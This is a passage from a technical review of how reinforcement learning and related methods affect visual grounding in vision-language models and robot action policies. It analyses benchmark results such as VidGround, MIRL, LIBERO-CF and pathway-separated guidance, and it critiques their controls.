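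The skill transferred little to other formats. Accuracy rose by at most 5.3 points on tables and on plots in another style with the point marked, although the tables left little room for improvement because the untrained model already scored 99% on them. Training only on the constructed plots also damaged other abilities. The table shows the results of mixing these plots with questions from ViRL39K, a general collection of image questions. The table's plot scores differ slightly from those above because they come from a different set of 20-point plots.

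| Share of constructed questions | Finding a described point | Held-out ViRL39K questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.0 | 50.9 |
| None | 46.0 | 54.8 |
| One third | 74.5 | 51.9 |
| Two thirds | 74.0 | 52.2 |
| All | 80.0 | 41.9 |

A third was enough for most of the gain on the plots, and ordinary accuracy barely changed. Each row comes from one training run, so the small differences mean little.

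Labelled points on a grid are much simpler than photographs, and a program can guarantee that only the image contains the answer. The two trained models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, are from the same family. The experiment shows that GRPO can teach a model to look at the image when the questions require it, but not that natural images would give gains this large.

### Rewriting and filtering real questions

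For photographs and videos, researchers have to write questions that need the image or select them from existing data. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. One was a harder version of the original question, two drew on simpler questions about details of the image, and the last was based on the image alone. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on each kind of question separately, using 440 of the images.

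Accuracy on questions of the same kind about the other 100 images rose by 17.1 to 26.7 points. On 200 questions from new sources, the untrained model scored 40.9% and the trained models scored 48.6% to 58.4%. The gain on new sources is better evidence, because some of the first gain may come from the answer format the reward encouraged.

Singla and colleagues conclude that training reduced the model's reliance on textual priors. Higher accuracy alone doesn't establish this, since a model can gain as much from better calculation or formatting. They also report no version trained without images. On Geometry3K, training without images would have accounted for half or more of the improvement. The improvement may not have come from rewriting the questions either. Six other open models scored only 5% to 9% on the original questions without the images, so those questions already depended on the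 images about as much as the new ones did. The version trained on rewritten originals also did best on new sources, ahead of the one trained on questions written from the image alone. It led the next best version by about six points, or roughly twelve questions.

In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang and colleagues filtered the 263,071 video and image questions used to train the model Video-R1. They had GPT-5-mini answer every question from the text alone, discarded the 30.9% it got right, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 181,710. They call this method VidGround. The table shows average accuracy on three video benchmarks, depending on how many frames of each video the model received.

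| Model | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.6 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| Supervised version | 50.9 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Video-R1, all questions | 52.0 | 53.9 | 53.3 |
| VidGround, filtered questions | 56.8 | 58.5 | 59.5 |

VidGround beat Video-R1 by 4.6 to 6.2 points with 31% less data. It also improved with more frames, whereas Video-R1 got slightly worse from 32 to 64 frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions that could be answered from text.

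The comparison can't establish that, because the two models were trained differently. The model for the unfiltered data was the published Video-R1, which had supervised training before reinforcement learning. The supervised version in the table scores two to four points below the untrained model. If Video-R1 started from a similar point, much of its deficit came from the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning on the unfiltered questions slightly improved it at 16 and 32 frames. A fair test would train the same starting model on the full set, on the filtered set and on a random selection of 181,710 questions. The random selection would show whether removing any 31% of the data helps just as much.

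The filter also shares B-Clean's weaknesses, since it discards questions that GPT-5-mini guessed correctly by luck and keeps those on which its prior was wrong. Training on the remaining questions could teach a model to avoid plausible answers, but there is little sign that this happened. At 16 frames, VidGround gained 2.2 points over the untrained model on the full benchmarks and 2.3 on the questions that needed the video, so it can't have lost much on questions whose plausible answer was right. Its gain was also not noticeably larger on the questions that needed the video.

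Stricter filtering did not clearly help. A version filtered by three models kept 160,837 questions and scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than VidGround, but one that kept 147,850 scored 0.3 to 1.1 points lower. If questions answerable from text were the main obstacle, removing more of them should have helped more, though the smaller sets were also less varied.

### Rewards for perception

Other researchers keep the questions and change what training encourages. Ye and colleagues review several such methods. Perception-aware policy optimisation (PAPO) leaves the reward unchanged but adds a term to the training objective that increases the KL divergence between the model's responses to the real image and its responses to the same image with parts masked. Visionary-R1 has the model write a caption before reasoning and rewards captions from which the question can be answered. Two methods are named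 Perception-R1. One rewards visual descriptions that a language model judges to be accurate. The other rewards measurable results, such as how much the model's bounding box overlaps the correct one or how close its count is to the correct number.

These additions differ in how closely they are tied to the right answer. An overlap score compares the model's output with a known location, while PAPO's term only compares the model's responses to real and masked images. In principle, a model could increase that term by responding strangely to masked images, without changing how it uses real ones.

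Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, reward a model for descriptions that depend on the image. For each word of a description, they measure how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty:

H(word | question, earlier words) − H(word | image, question, earlier words)

The model first writes ten descriptions, and each description's score is the average over that description. The model then writes two complete lines of reasoning for each of the six highest-scoring descriptions, and a correct final answer earns the usual reward. All ten descriptions also earn a reward based on their own scores.

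The score predicts success fairly well. Across attempts on the MathVista benchmark grouped by score, accuracy rose from about 32% in the lowest group to 80% in the highest. The researchers had removed questions that the model could answer without the image, so a strong prior can't fully explain this pattern. Easy images might fully explain it, since a clear diagram would give both a confident description and a correct answer.

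The formula resembles the mutual information between image and answer, but for a single image the difference can be negative. The dim photograph that lowers the odds of a yellow banana from 9:1 to 9:4 raises the uncertainty about the colour from 0.47 to 0.89 bits, so a model that weighed the photograph correctly would score −0.42. A model that wrongly became certain the banana was green would score +0.47. The score measures how much more confident the image makes the model, so a misreading scores as high as an equally confident accurate reading.

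MIRL averaged 70.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training with the same number of complete answers and 54.8% for the untrained model. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the ordinary reward for correct answers. On RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs, ordinary training lowered accuracy from 59.4% to between 55.0% and 58.8%, while MIRL reached 60.3%. This difference would be expected if MIRL improved perception, as it is meant to, but a smaller version of MIRL scored only 54.6% on the same benchmark.

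Zhang and colleagues included a control that continued six descriptions chosen at random instead of the six with the highest scores. It scored 72.6% on mathematics, compared with MIRL's average of 73.4% on its three mathematics benchmarks. Choosing descriptions by their dependence on the image therefore added less than one percentage point. But this control doesn't test the reward for descriptions. They report that this reward mainly stabilises training and helps the model adopt the required format sooner.

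Testing the reward would require a closer equivalent of the random cues that Shrestha and colleagues gave to HINT and SCR. Researchers could shuffle the scores among MIRL's ten descriptions before turning them into rewards, and shuffle the judge's scores for Perception-R1. Ye and colleagues mention no such test in their review of these methods. It would be especially useful for the Qwen models on which much of this research relies, because *Spurious Rewards* (2026) found that some Qwen models get better at mathematics even when the rewards are random or wrong.

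Zhao and colleagues also added a reward for reasoning traces whose conclusion matched the final answer, which restored agreement between the two. When they combined this reward with training on true and false captions, however, training became unstable and sometimes settled on a shortcut. The trace and answer can agree perfectly even when both come from the caption rather than the image.

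## Reinforcement learning in interactive environments

A question about a picture often gives away part of its answer, but the instruction to an agent usually doesn't. In FrozenLake, a small computer game, the agent gets a picture of a frozen lake and must reach a goal without falling into holes. The instruction is the same in every episode and doesn't include the holes' locations. An agent that misreads the picture will probably fall in and earn no reward. The ice is also slippery, so the agent may slide sideways and have to find its new position in the next picture. A model trained to imitate a fixed set of expert moves never experiences the results of its own mistakes during training.

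Looking at the environment helps an agent more when tasks are longer. Suppose a task takes ten moves, one wrong move ends it, and the most common move is right 70% of the time at each step. An agent that always makes the most common move completes 2.8% of its tasks (0.7¹⁰). An agent that looks before each move, and is right 95% of the time, completes 60%. On single questions, the same agents would score 70% and 95%.

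This advantage disappears if layouts repeat. If the bananas are on the left-hand shelf in 90 of 100 kitchens, an agent that always goes left earns 90% of the possible reward, and reinforcement learning strengthens the habit just as it strengthened the answer "yellow". The success rate can also rise because the agent has learned the routine of a task, even if its visual perception has not improved.

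### Task success and questions about the scene

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO for 150 steps in each of four environments: FrozenLake, EzPoints (combine two cards to make 12), Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) and Navigation (find objects in simulated homes). They also asked the model separate questions about still images from each environment, to check whether training had improved its perception or only its play. The table gives percentages.

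| Environment | Task success, before → after | Question about the scene | Untrained accuracy on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 15.6 → 78.1 | How many holes? | 28.9 |
| EzPoints | 1.6 → 81.3 | Value of the circled card? | 82.2 |
| Sokoban | 13.5 → 80.4 | How many boxes? | 25.0 |
| Navigation | Similar rise | Which object is in front? | 78.8 |

Accuracy on the questions rose in all four environments, but by at most about 11 points, far less than the rise in task success. Three of the test sets had only 140 to 180 images, so 11 points would be 15 to 20 answers.

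EzPoints is the clearest case of learning a routine. Even with the cards deliberately blurred, the untrained model could read 82% of them, but it won fewer than 2% of its games. Every game takes the same four steps: a number, an operator, the other number and an equals sign. Most of the improvement must have come from learning these steps. The game also requires less reading than it seems to. If the cards run from 2 to 10, only seven pairs make 12 by addition or multiplication, so a model that reads one card has at most two candidates for the other.

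For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to imitate 2,400 expert trajectories per environment, which brought no gain on the questions about the scene. They suggest that exploring and learning from feedback builds better grounding than copying. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because imitation used a learning rate ten times higher and taught the model to write its reasoning in a fixed template, whereas the FrozenLake and EzPoints questions called for a bare number. Some of the gap could come from damage caused by supervised training, which other studies have also found.

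The study has no control trained on blank images. On static geometry questions, such training produced half or more of the gain. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better use of the images and how much from other changes, such as following the answer format. Evidence from inside the model helps separate the two because it doesn't depend on how the model words its answers.

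### Probes and an attention bias

Zhang and colleagues saved the model at regular intervals during training and took its activations from three places: the output of the vision encoder, a middle layer of the language model and the final layer. At each place they trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the right answer from the activations. The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent, including results from a second experiment with the newer Qwen3-VL-4B.

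| Where the probe reads | FrozenLake, 3B | Sokoban, 3B | FrozenLake, Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 65.6–68.9 throughout | 20.7–23.6 throughout | 70.6–74.4 throughout |
| Middle layer | 80.6 → 91.7 | 47.9 → 63.6 | 78.9 → 85.0 |
| Final layer | 80.6 → 85.6 | 46.4 → 60.7 | 88.9 → 91.7 |

The encoder's scores stayed roughly flat while the later layers' scores rose, mostly in the first third of training. Before training, a probe could recover the number of holes from the middle layer in 81% of images, but the model answered correctly in only 29%. This looks like what Veikherman and colleagues found, where evidence was encoded but not used, although the probe had the advantage of 720 labelled examples.

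The flat encoder scores do not prove that training left the encoder unchanged. All the language model's information about a picture comes through the encoder, so the encoder's output must contain at least as much information about the boxes as the middle layer does. Yet the Sokoban probe scored about 22% on the encoder and 48% on the middle layer. A probe therefore measures how easily a small classifier can extract the information, and the encoder could have changed in ways this classifier missed. The rise in scores at the later layers is still good evidence that training made visual information easier to use.

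To explain the rise, the researchers measured attention, dividing the average per image token by the average over all tokens. This ratio rose only from 0.340 to 0.358 during training, while the same ratio for text fell from 2.698 to 2.660. If every token is either image or text, these figures imply that the image's share of total attention rose from about 24% to 26%.

They then tested whether more attention to the image would help the untrained model. In the later half of the layers, they added a constant λ to the attention score of every image token:

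attention weights = softmax(scores + λ·M)

M is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text, so the bias multiplies the weight of each image token by e^λ before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points in FrozenLake (nine more correct answers), 2.9 in Sokoban, 1.8 in Navigation and 1.1 in EzPoints (two more correct answers). Applying the same bias to text tokens instead lowered FrozenLake accuracy by 5.6 points.

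The intervention shows that attention to the image can matter, but attention probably doesn't explain most of what reinforcement learning did. The shift from 24% to 26% in training corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.07. The smallest non-zero value the researchers tried was 0.25, so the intervention changed attention considerably more than training did, but it brought only part of the gain. In FrozenLake, the bias also added 3.9 to 7.8 points to models that had already had reinforcement learning. If training had worked mainly by redirecting attention, the bias should have added less.

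All the questions came from the environments the model had trained in, so the study doesn't show that the improvement carries over to other pictures. It is still a mild test of transfer, because the agent never had to count holes to avoid them.

### Robots trained by imitation and by reward

Robot policies offer a more practical comparison of the two kinds of training. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter policy, to put objects on a plate in simulation. One version imitated 16,000 demonstrations, the point after which more data stopped helping. The other learned from rewards of 0.1 for holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it.

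They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has the same clipped objective as GRPO but also learns to predict the future reward V from each situation. In its simplest form, the advantage of an action is

A = reward + γ·V(next situation) − V(current situation)

where γ, at most one, discounts later rewards. If a movement towards the wrong object makes success less likely, V falls and that particular movement gets a negative advantage. GRPO makes no such prediction, and every version of it that the researchers tried did worse than PPO on this task.

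The table shows success rates in percent. The last two columns show how much of its success under training conditions each policy lost when the conditions changed.

| Test | Imitation | RL | Loss, imitation | Loss, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 | – | – |
| New table | 71.9 | 84.4 | 8 | 10 |
| Strong new textures | 55.7 | 63.0 | 29 | 33 |
| Strong image noise | 50.5 | 66.7 | 35 | 29 |
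| New wording of the instruction | 67.2 | 89.1 | 14 | 5 |
| New object | 45.3 | 71.4 | 42 | 24 |
| New positions | 56.8 | 80.7 | 27 | 14 |
| Object moved during the task | 28.6 | 74.5 | 63 | 21 |

Reinforcement learning did better in every row, but both policies lost about the same proportion of their success when appearance changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method makes a policy robust to visual changes beyond those in its training.

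RL's gain over imitation on new objects came mostly after the grasp, since the two policies differed less in how often they grasped the right object (81.8% for imitation, 87.5% for RL). When the robot had to pick the named object from two familiar ones, the rates were 79.7% for imitation and 82.3% for RL, a difference that could be due to chance. With two unfamiliar objects, the gap was wider, at 65.6% and 75.0%.

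The best evidence of grounding is the test in which the object jumps to a new place at the fifth step. OpenVLA receives only the latest image, and to succeed it must change its actions when the image changes. The imitation policy often continued as before, probably because the demonstrations contained no such situations. The policy trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, had made and corrected many mistakes of its own during training.

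Later work supports both the overall gain and its limits. *Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained two newer policies, π0 and π0.5, by both methods. On the ManiSkill3 benchmark, reinforcement learning raised π0.5's success rate from 55.3% to 81.5% in familiar conditions and from 34.2% to 48.6% in unfamiliar ones. The gap between the two conditions widened from 21 to 33 points, but the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar success barely changed, from 62% to 60%. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) applied reinforcement learning in a single simulator, and success on other benchmarks changed by less than one point.

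Li and colleagues also found that the robot's attempts became more alike during training while its successful attempts became more varied. They added a bonus for successes that differ from the other attempts at the same task, which raised average success in unfamiliar conditions from 71.1% to 73.1% for π0.5 and from 48.1% to 53.4% for π0. Shuffling the bonuses among the successful attempts gave worse results, which suggests that it mattered which successes received them. The work on perception rewards for image questions lacked this kind of control.

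### Telling the robot which changes matter

A reward for success doesn't specify which parts of the image should affect the robot's movements. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, therefore gave the policy two altered copies of each image. One has a different background and no distracting objects, so the right movement is the same. The other shows the target object in a new position or orientation, much like a counterfactual pair. They added two terms to the PPO loss:

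L = L(PPO) + α·KL(original, new background) − β·min(c, KL(original, moved target))

Each KL term measures how much the policy's movements differ between the two images, and c caps the reward for this difference. The table shows π0.5's success rate, in percent, under conditions that were not in its training data.

| Training | New texture | New lighting | New target pose | More clutter | Average |
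|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| With background term | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| With moved-target term | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| With both | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

Most of the gain came from learning what to ignore. The moved-target term alone lowered success on new target poses, where it should have helped most, probably because it rewards any difference in movement, including a wrong one. PAPO's term for masked images has the same weakness.

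### Reasoning models that ask a separate model what it sees

GVQA (2018) separated visual recognition from answering to keep language priors from influencing its answers. VISTA, introduced in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses a similar separation. A text-only language model receives the question and asks a frozen vision model for simple facts, such as what two men are holding. The vision model sees the image and one query at a time, never the original question, and is instructed to reject queries that require inference. Reinforcement learning trains only the text model, with its queries as actions and the vision model's replies as observations.

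The researchers trained VISTA on 641 questions, after removing those that text-only models could answer. They compared it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is also VISTA's vision model. SpuriVerse contains misleading visual cues, such as scaffolding behind men who are not building anything. MMVP tests fine visual differences, and SeedBench covers ordinary scenes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| System | SpuriVerse | MMVP | SeedBench |
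|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, direct answer | 37.5 | 51.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, step by step | 47.4 | 52.7 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, after RL | 44.5 | 53.3 | 78.0 |
| VISTA, before RL | 46.3 | 46.7 | 68.9 |
| VISTA, after RL | 53.8 | 50.0 | 76.4 |

Ye and colleagues emphasise VISTA's gain of 16.3 points over direct answers on SpuriVerse, but the fairer comparison is with step-by-step answers, where the gain is 6.4. Training the vision-language model itself on the same 641 questions lowered its SpuriVerse score by 2.9 points, though VISTA's learning rate was ten times higher. Removing questions that a model can answer from the text alone guards against the language prior, but not against misleading cues in the picture.

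A drawback of separating the two models is that the text model can only use what the vision model reports. When people examined 100 of VISTA's wrong answers, they traced 56% to the vision model and 28% to the text model. Letting the vision model answer every query raised the SeedBench score slightly, to 77.3%, and lowered the SpuriVerse score to 51.4%.

*PRISM* (Aissi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to an agent doing household tasks in the simulator ALFWorld. A vision model describes the scene, and a language model given the goal generates questions about whatever is missing from the description. The language model then condenses the replies into a short description and chooses an action. The main version completed 77% of tasks after imitation learning and 80% after further reinforcement learning, compared with 69% for a single vision-language model trained by imitation.

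In a version with a smaller language model, most of the gain came from the questions. A single vision-language model completed 68% of tasks. Separating description from action raised this only to 69%, and adding the questions raised it to 75%. When the researchers instead told the vision model the goal and asked for a description, success fell to 64% and the model described objects that were not there. The goal seems to have acted as a language prior on perception.

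Aissi and colleagues also replaced the language model's questions with ones that people had written for these tasks. Success rose to 77% and stayed there when the true answers replaced the vision model's. Evidently, the vision model could answer the right questions about these simple scenes, even though its general descriptions often left out the facts the agent needed.

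## Robot policies that follow the familiar scene or the familiar instruction

Robot policies can make the opposite mistake to early visual question answering systems, acting on the image and ignoring the words. Suppose the robot picks up the cup in every demonstration from a certain kitchen. A policy trained on these demonstrations can recognise the kitchen and reach for the cup without using the instruction. If someone asks for the bottle, it may still pick up the cup.

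Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the incentive with a bound much like the one for images and answers. Let L be the instruction, V the image and A the action. The most that reading the instruction can save in log loss is again the conditional mutual information, here between instruction and action. Mutual information is symmetric, so this also equals the amount by which seeing the action reduces uncertainty about the instruction:

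I(L;A|V) = H(L|V) − H(L|A,V) ≤ H(L|V)

If each scene comes with a single instruction, H(L|V) is zero and the instruction can't improve the prediction. If each scene comes with two equally likely instructions, H(L|V) is one bit, and a policy that reads the instruction gains the whole bit when the two call for different movements. If 90 of 100 demonstrations in the kitchen involve the cup and 10 the bottle, the policy can gain at most 0.47 bits, as with the yellow and green bananas.

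Even in a scene with two possible tasks, a policy doesn't need the instruction for most of a demonstration, because the image alone reveals the task once the arm is visibly on its way to the cup. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related imbalance between the many images and movements in a demonstration and its single instruction. A policy could therefore predict nearly every movement well without using the instruction and still fail half of its tasks by setting off towards the wrong object.

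### Policies without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained one policy with instructions and another of the same kind without them. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark, the policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the other. With 50 trials per task, chance could explain a gap of this size.

They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *When Vision Overrides Language* reports a different test on the same tasks, in which three policies were trained with instructions that were removed only at test time. The table shows success rates in percent, first with the instruction and then without it.

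| LIBERO suite | Trained without (Lian and colleagues) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 → 90.2 | 97.6 → 83.2 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 68.2 |
| Object | 98.8 → 99.6 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 98.2 → 56.6 |
| Long | 92.0 → 86.0 | 94.5 → 85.0 | 85.2 → 15.6 | 92.4 → 71.6 |
| Goal | 97.4 → 9.8 | 97.9 → 10.0 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 98.0 → 10.2 |

In the Goal suite, all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the entropy of the instruction given the scene, H(L|V), is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A policy that can't read the instruction should do the right task about one time in ten, and three of the four policies almost exactly matched that rate. In the other suites, a policy can identify the task from the scene alone.

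π0 is the exception. The Object scenes contain enough information to succeed 99.6% of the time without instructions, but π0 managed only 26.8%. The bound describes what a policy gains from reading the instruction in training, not whether it will read it. π0 had evidently come to depend on instructions that it didn't need, although an empty instruction is also unlike anything in its training and may have disrupted it for that reason.

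Lian and colleagues also trained on real robot data from more varied scenes. On this data, the policy without instructions had a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy with instructions, and it almost never succeeded in a new simulated environment. They treat this failure as the key evidence that policies learn to rely on the scene. This evidence seems weaker than the LIBERO results, because a policy that isn't given its task will fail in an unfamiliar scene regardless of what ordinary policies have learned.

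### A new request in a familiar scene

*When Vision Overrides Language* also introduced LIBERO-CF, which pairs LIBERO's layouts with instructions for other tasks that are possible in them. The robot might have to pick up something that was only part of the background in training. The researchers recorded how often the gripper touched the requested object, how often the robot completed the requested task, and how often it completed the scene's original task instead. The table gives averages in percent.

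| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

Lack of skill explains only some of these failures. In one part of the benchmark, the researchers removed the original task's object but kept the new instruction, and average success rose from 20% to 40%.

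Their remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), resembles CF-VQA's subtraction of a question-only effect, with the roles of image and language exchanged. The policy predicts a movement with the instruction and another without it, and CAG exaggerates the difference:

a(CAG) = a(without) + ω · [a(with) − a(without)]

Suppose the familiar object is on the left and the requested one is on the right. The policy would move the arm 10 cm left without the instruction and 4 cm left with it. CAG moves the arm 1 cm left at ω = 1.5, the value used for π0 and π0.5, and 8 cm right at ω = 3. If the instruction doesn't change what the policy does, CAG has no difference to exaggerate. This may be why CAG hardly helped OpenVLA-OFT, which touched the requested object 5.8% of the time when using it.

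For π0.5, CAG raised success on the requested tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained vision-only policy supplied the movement without the instruction. Success on the original tasks changed more, falling from 60.9% to 43.5% and 36.2% respectively. So in many cases CAG stopped the robot from wrongly doing the original task but didn't get it to complete the requested one.

The researchers also tried removing the instruction at random during training, a common way to prepare image generators for this kind of guidance. With π0.5 on the spatial tasks, this lowered success on the requested task from 24.4% to 3.7% and raised success on the original task from 56.9% to 86.5%. This fits the bound, since the training scenes revealed the task and the policy got even more practice acting without the instruction.

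Instructions can also mislead a policy that does respond to them. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task with two objects, one above the other. The instruction identifies the object to grasp either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). The researchers recombined instructions and layouts so that the red object, for example, was now at the top. All the objects and positions had appeared in training, so the robots had practised the necessary movements. The table shows how often each policy grasped the right object. Guessing would give 50%.

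| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

GR00T-N1.6 had learned to move down when the instruction said "red", wherever the red object was, and it scored far below chance on colours. Networks from 2018 did the same on yes/no questions in VQA-CP, for a similar reason. Being-H0.5 mostly chose the upper object, whatever the instruction. A test with only one kind of instruction could have made either policy look competent.

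### Moving the object and changing the request

When a robot reaches for the wrong place, it may be repeating the task it associates with the scene, or going to where the named object used to be. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, call these the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut. They distinguished the two shortcuts using two changes from LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO in which a policy can't succeed by replaying its training. One change swaps the requested object with another and keeps the instruction, while the other keeps the scene and asks for a different object.

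Moving the object isn't enough to separate the shortcuts, because both lead to the old place. Changing the request separates them if the researchers choose scenes in which the three possible destinations differ:

| What the policy follows | Object moved, same request | Same scene, new request |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The object's old place | The place of the scene's original task |
| Instruction | The object's old place | Where the newly requested object stood in training |
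| Current image | The object | The newly requested object |

Zhang and colleagues tested six policies on five LIBERO-Object tasks. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows the robot's choice of target even if it then drops the object. Each percentage in the table is out of 100 or 200 attempts. The remaining attempts ended elsewhere.

| Policy | Moved: reached object | Moved: old place | New request: scene's original task | New request: object's training place | New request: reached object |
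|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TurboVLA | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 0.0 | 100.0 | 83.5 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| π0-FAST | 0.0 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 21.0 | 60.5 | 18.0 | 78.5 | 1.0 |

Three policies followed the scene, and the three π models mostly followed the instruction to a memorised place. This agrees with the tests without an instruction, where OpenVLA-OFT kept most of its success and π0 lost most of it. However, π0 completed the original task in 45% of attempts on LIBERO-CF, perhaps because that benchmark often asks for objects that no training instruction mentioned, so the policy had no memorised place to go to.

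The instruction shortcut is a language prior in which the answer is a place. By a similar bound, the image can reduce uncertainty about the place by at most H(place | instruction), which is small if the soup is always in about the same spot. In LIBERO-Object, the instruction can be predicted from the scene and the place from the instruction, so both shortcuts fit the training data about as well as looking for the soup does. Which of the three a policy learns must then depend on the model and its earlier training.

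### Cutting the paths from instruction to action

π0.5 was the only one of the six that ever reached a moved object, so it may have been able to find the object more often than it did. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the words naming an object attended to that object's part of the image after it had moved. In π0.5 this attention was 6.4 times the image average, and it dropped to 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. In the four other policies they measured, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. The difference between the π models already existed before any of them had trained on LIBERO.

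Attention doesn't show what caused a movement, so the researchers intervened on the two paths through which the instruction can affect movement in π0.5. In the first, image tokens attend to the instruction, which marks the named object in the picture, and the part of the model that generates movements then attends to the image tokens. In the second, that part attends to the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each path by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, and left the image and instruction unchanged.

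If π0.5 finds the object but doesn't use the information, cutting the path through the image should make no difference. If it uses the information but the direct path overrides it, cutting the path through the image should reduce reaches and cutting the direct path should increase them. The table shows the results with moved objects, as counts out of 200.

| Path cut | Reached moved object | Went to old place | Completed the task |
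|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where the policy had learned to go for other tasks, and the researchers did not count reaches there. With those reaches included, cutting the direct path raised the total from 43 to 104. The robot could complete more tasks than the table has reaches because the table leaves those reaches out.

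Before the cuts, both policies mostly went to the old place, but the results suggest different causes. Although π0.5 located the object and used its location, the direct path usually overrode this evidence, which is the fault that was hard to isolate in vision-language models. π0 made no counted reaches after either cut, and its attention never followed the object, so it probably had no usable location to override.

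In familiar scenes, π0.5 reached the object in all 200 attempts with both paths intact and in 199 with the direct path cut. In a repeat with 250 attempts, it reached the object 213 times with the path through the image cut and the direct path intact. Either path was usually enough when the object was where it had been in training, so the standard benchmark could not show which path the policy relied on.

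A further test supports the idea that the direct path carries a memorised place. Zhang and colleagues gave the image tokens the correct instruction for the orange juice and gave the direct path an instruction for a different object. The gripper then closed where that other object had been in training in 16 of 50 attempts, and never did so when the direct path carried the correct instruction or nothing. In the only other task they tried, the alphabet soup, the other instruction instead mainly stopped the arm from going to where the soup had been in training, much as cutting the path did.

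The paths don't fully separate the two influences. With both paths cut, no instruction could reach the part that generates movements, but π0.5 still went to the old place in 86 of 200 attempts. It must have been responding to the image alone, so this policy also relies partly on the scene shortcut.

### Strengthening one path and weakening the other

Removing the direct path still left most of the moved objects unreached by the strict count. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), which also strengthens the path through the image. π0.5 generates a short series of movements by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. At each step it predicts a velocity v, which is the direction and amount by which to change the draft. PSG calculates v three times, once normally and once with each path cut. The differences give the effect of each path:

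v(image) = v − v with the path through the image cut

v(direct) = v − v with the direct path cut

PSG then replaces v with

v + a · v(image) − b · v(direct)

The researchers used a = 5 and b = 1, so PSG removes the direct effect and adds five times the image effect. For the path through the image, PSG cuts only the main camera's access to the words that name objects.

A simplified example shows why it matters to treat the paths separately. Let positive velocities point towards the moved object and negative ones towards its old place. Suppose the normal velocity is −2, but would be −3 without the path through the image and +1 without the direct path. The image effect is then +1 and the direct effect is −3, so PSG gives −2 + 5 + 3 = +6, towards the object. If the two effects simply add up, removing the whole instruction gives a velocity of 0. CAG with ω = 1.5 then gives −3, which sends the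 arm towards the old place more strongly than the normal velocity does.

Something similar happened with the alphabet soup. With CAG, π0.5 reached for the soup in 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21. Most of the other attempts ended at the butter, which was now where the soup had been. The table compares the methods across the tests, in percent.

| Test | π0.5 | With CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
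| Moved objects, LIBERO-Object: reached | 22.0 | 26.6 | 52.6 |
| Moved objects, LIBERO-Object: succeeded | 16.6 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Moved objects, three suites: succeeded | 31.7 | 29.6 | 44.7 |
| New requests, LIBERO-CF: succeeded | 12.3 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| Original LIBERO tasks: succeeded | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |

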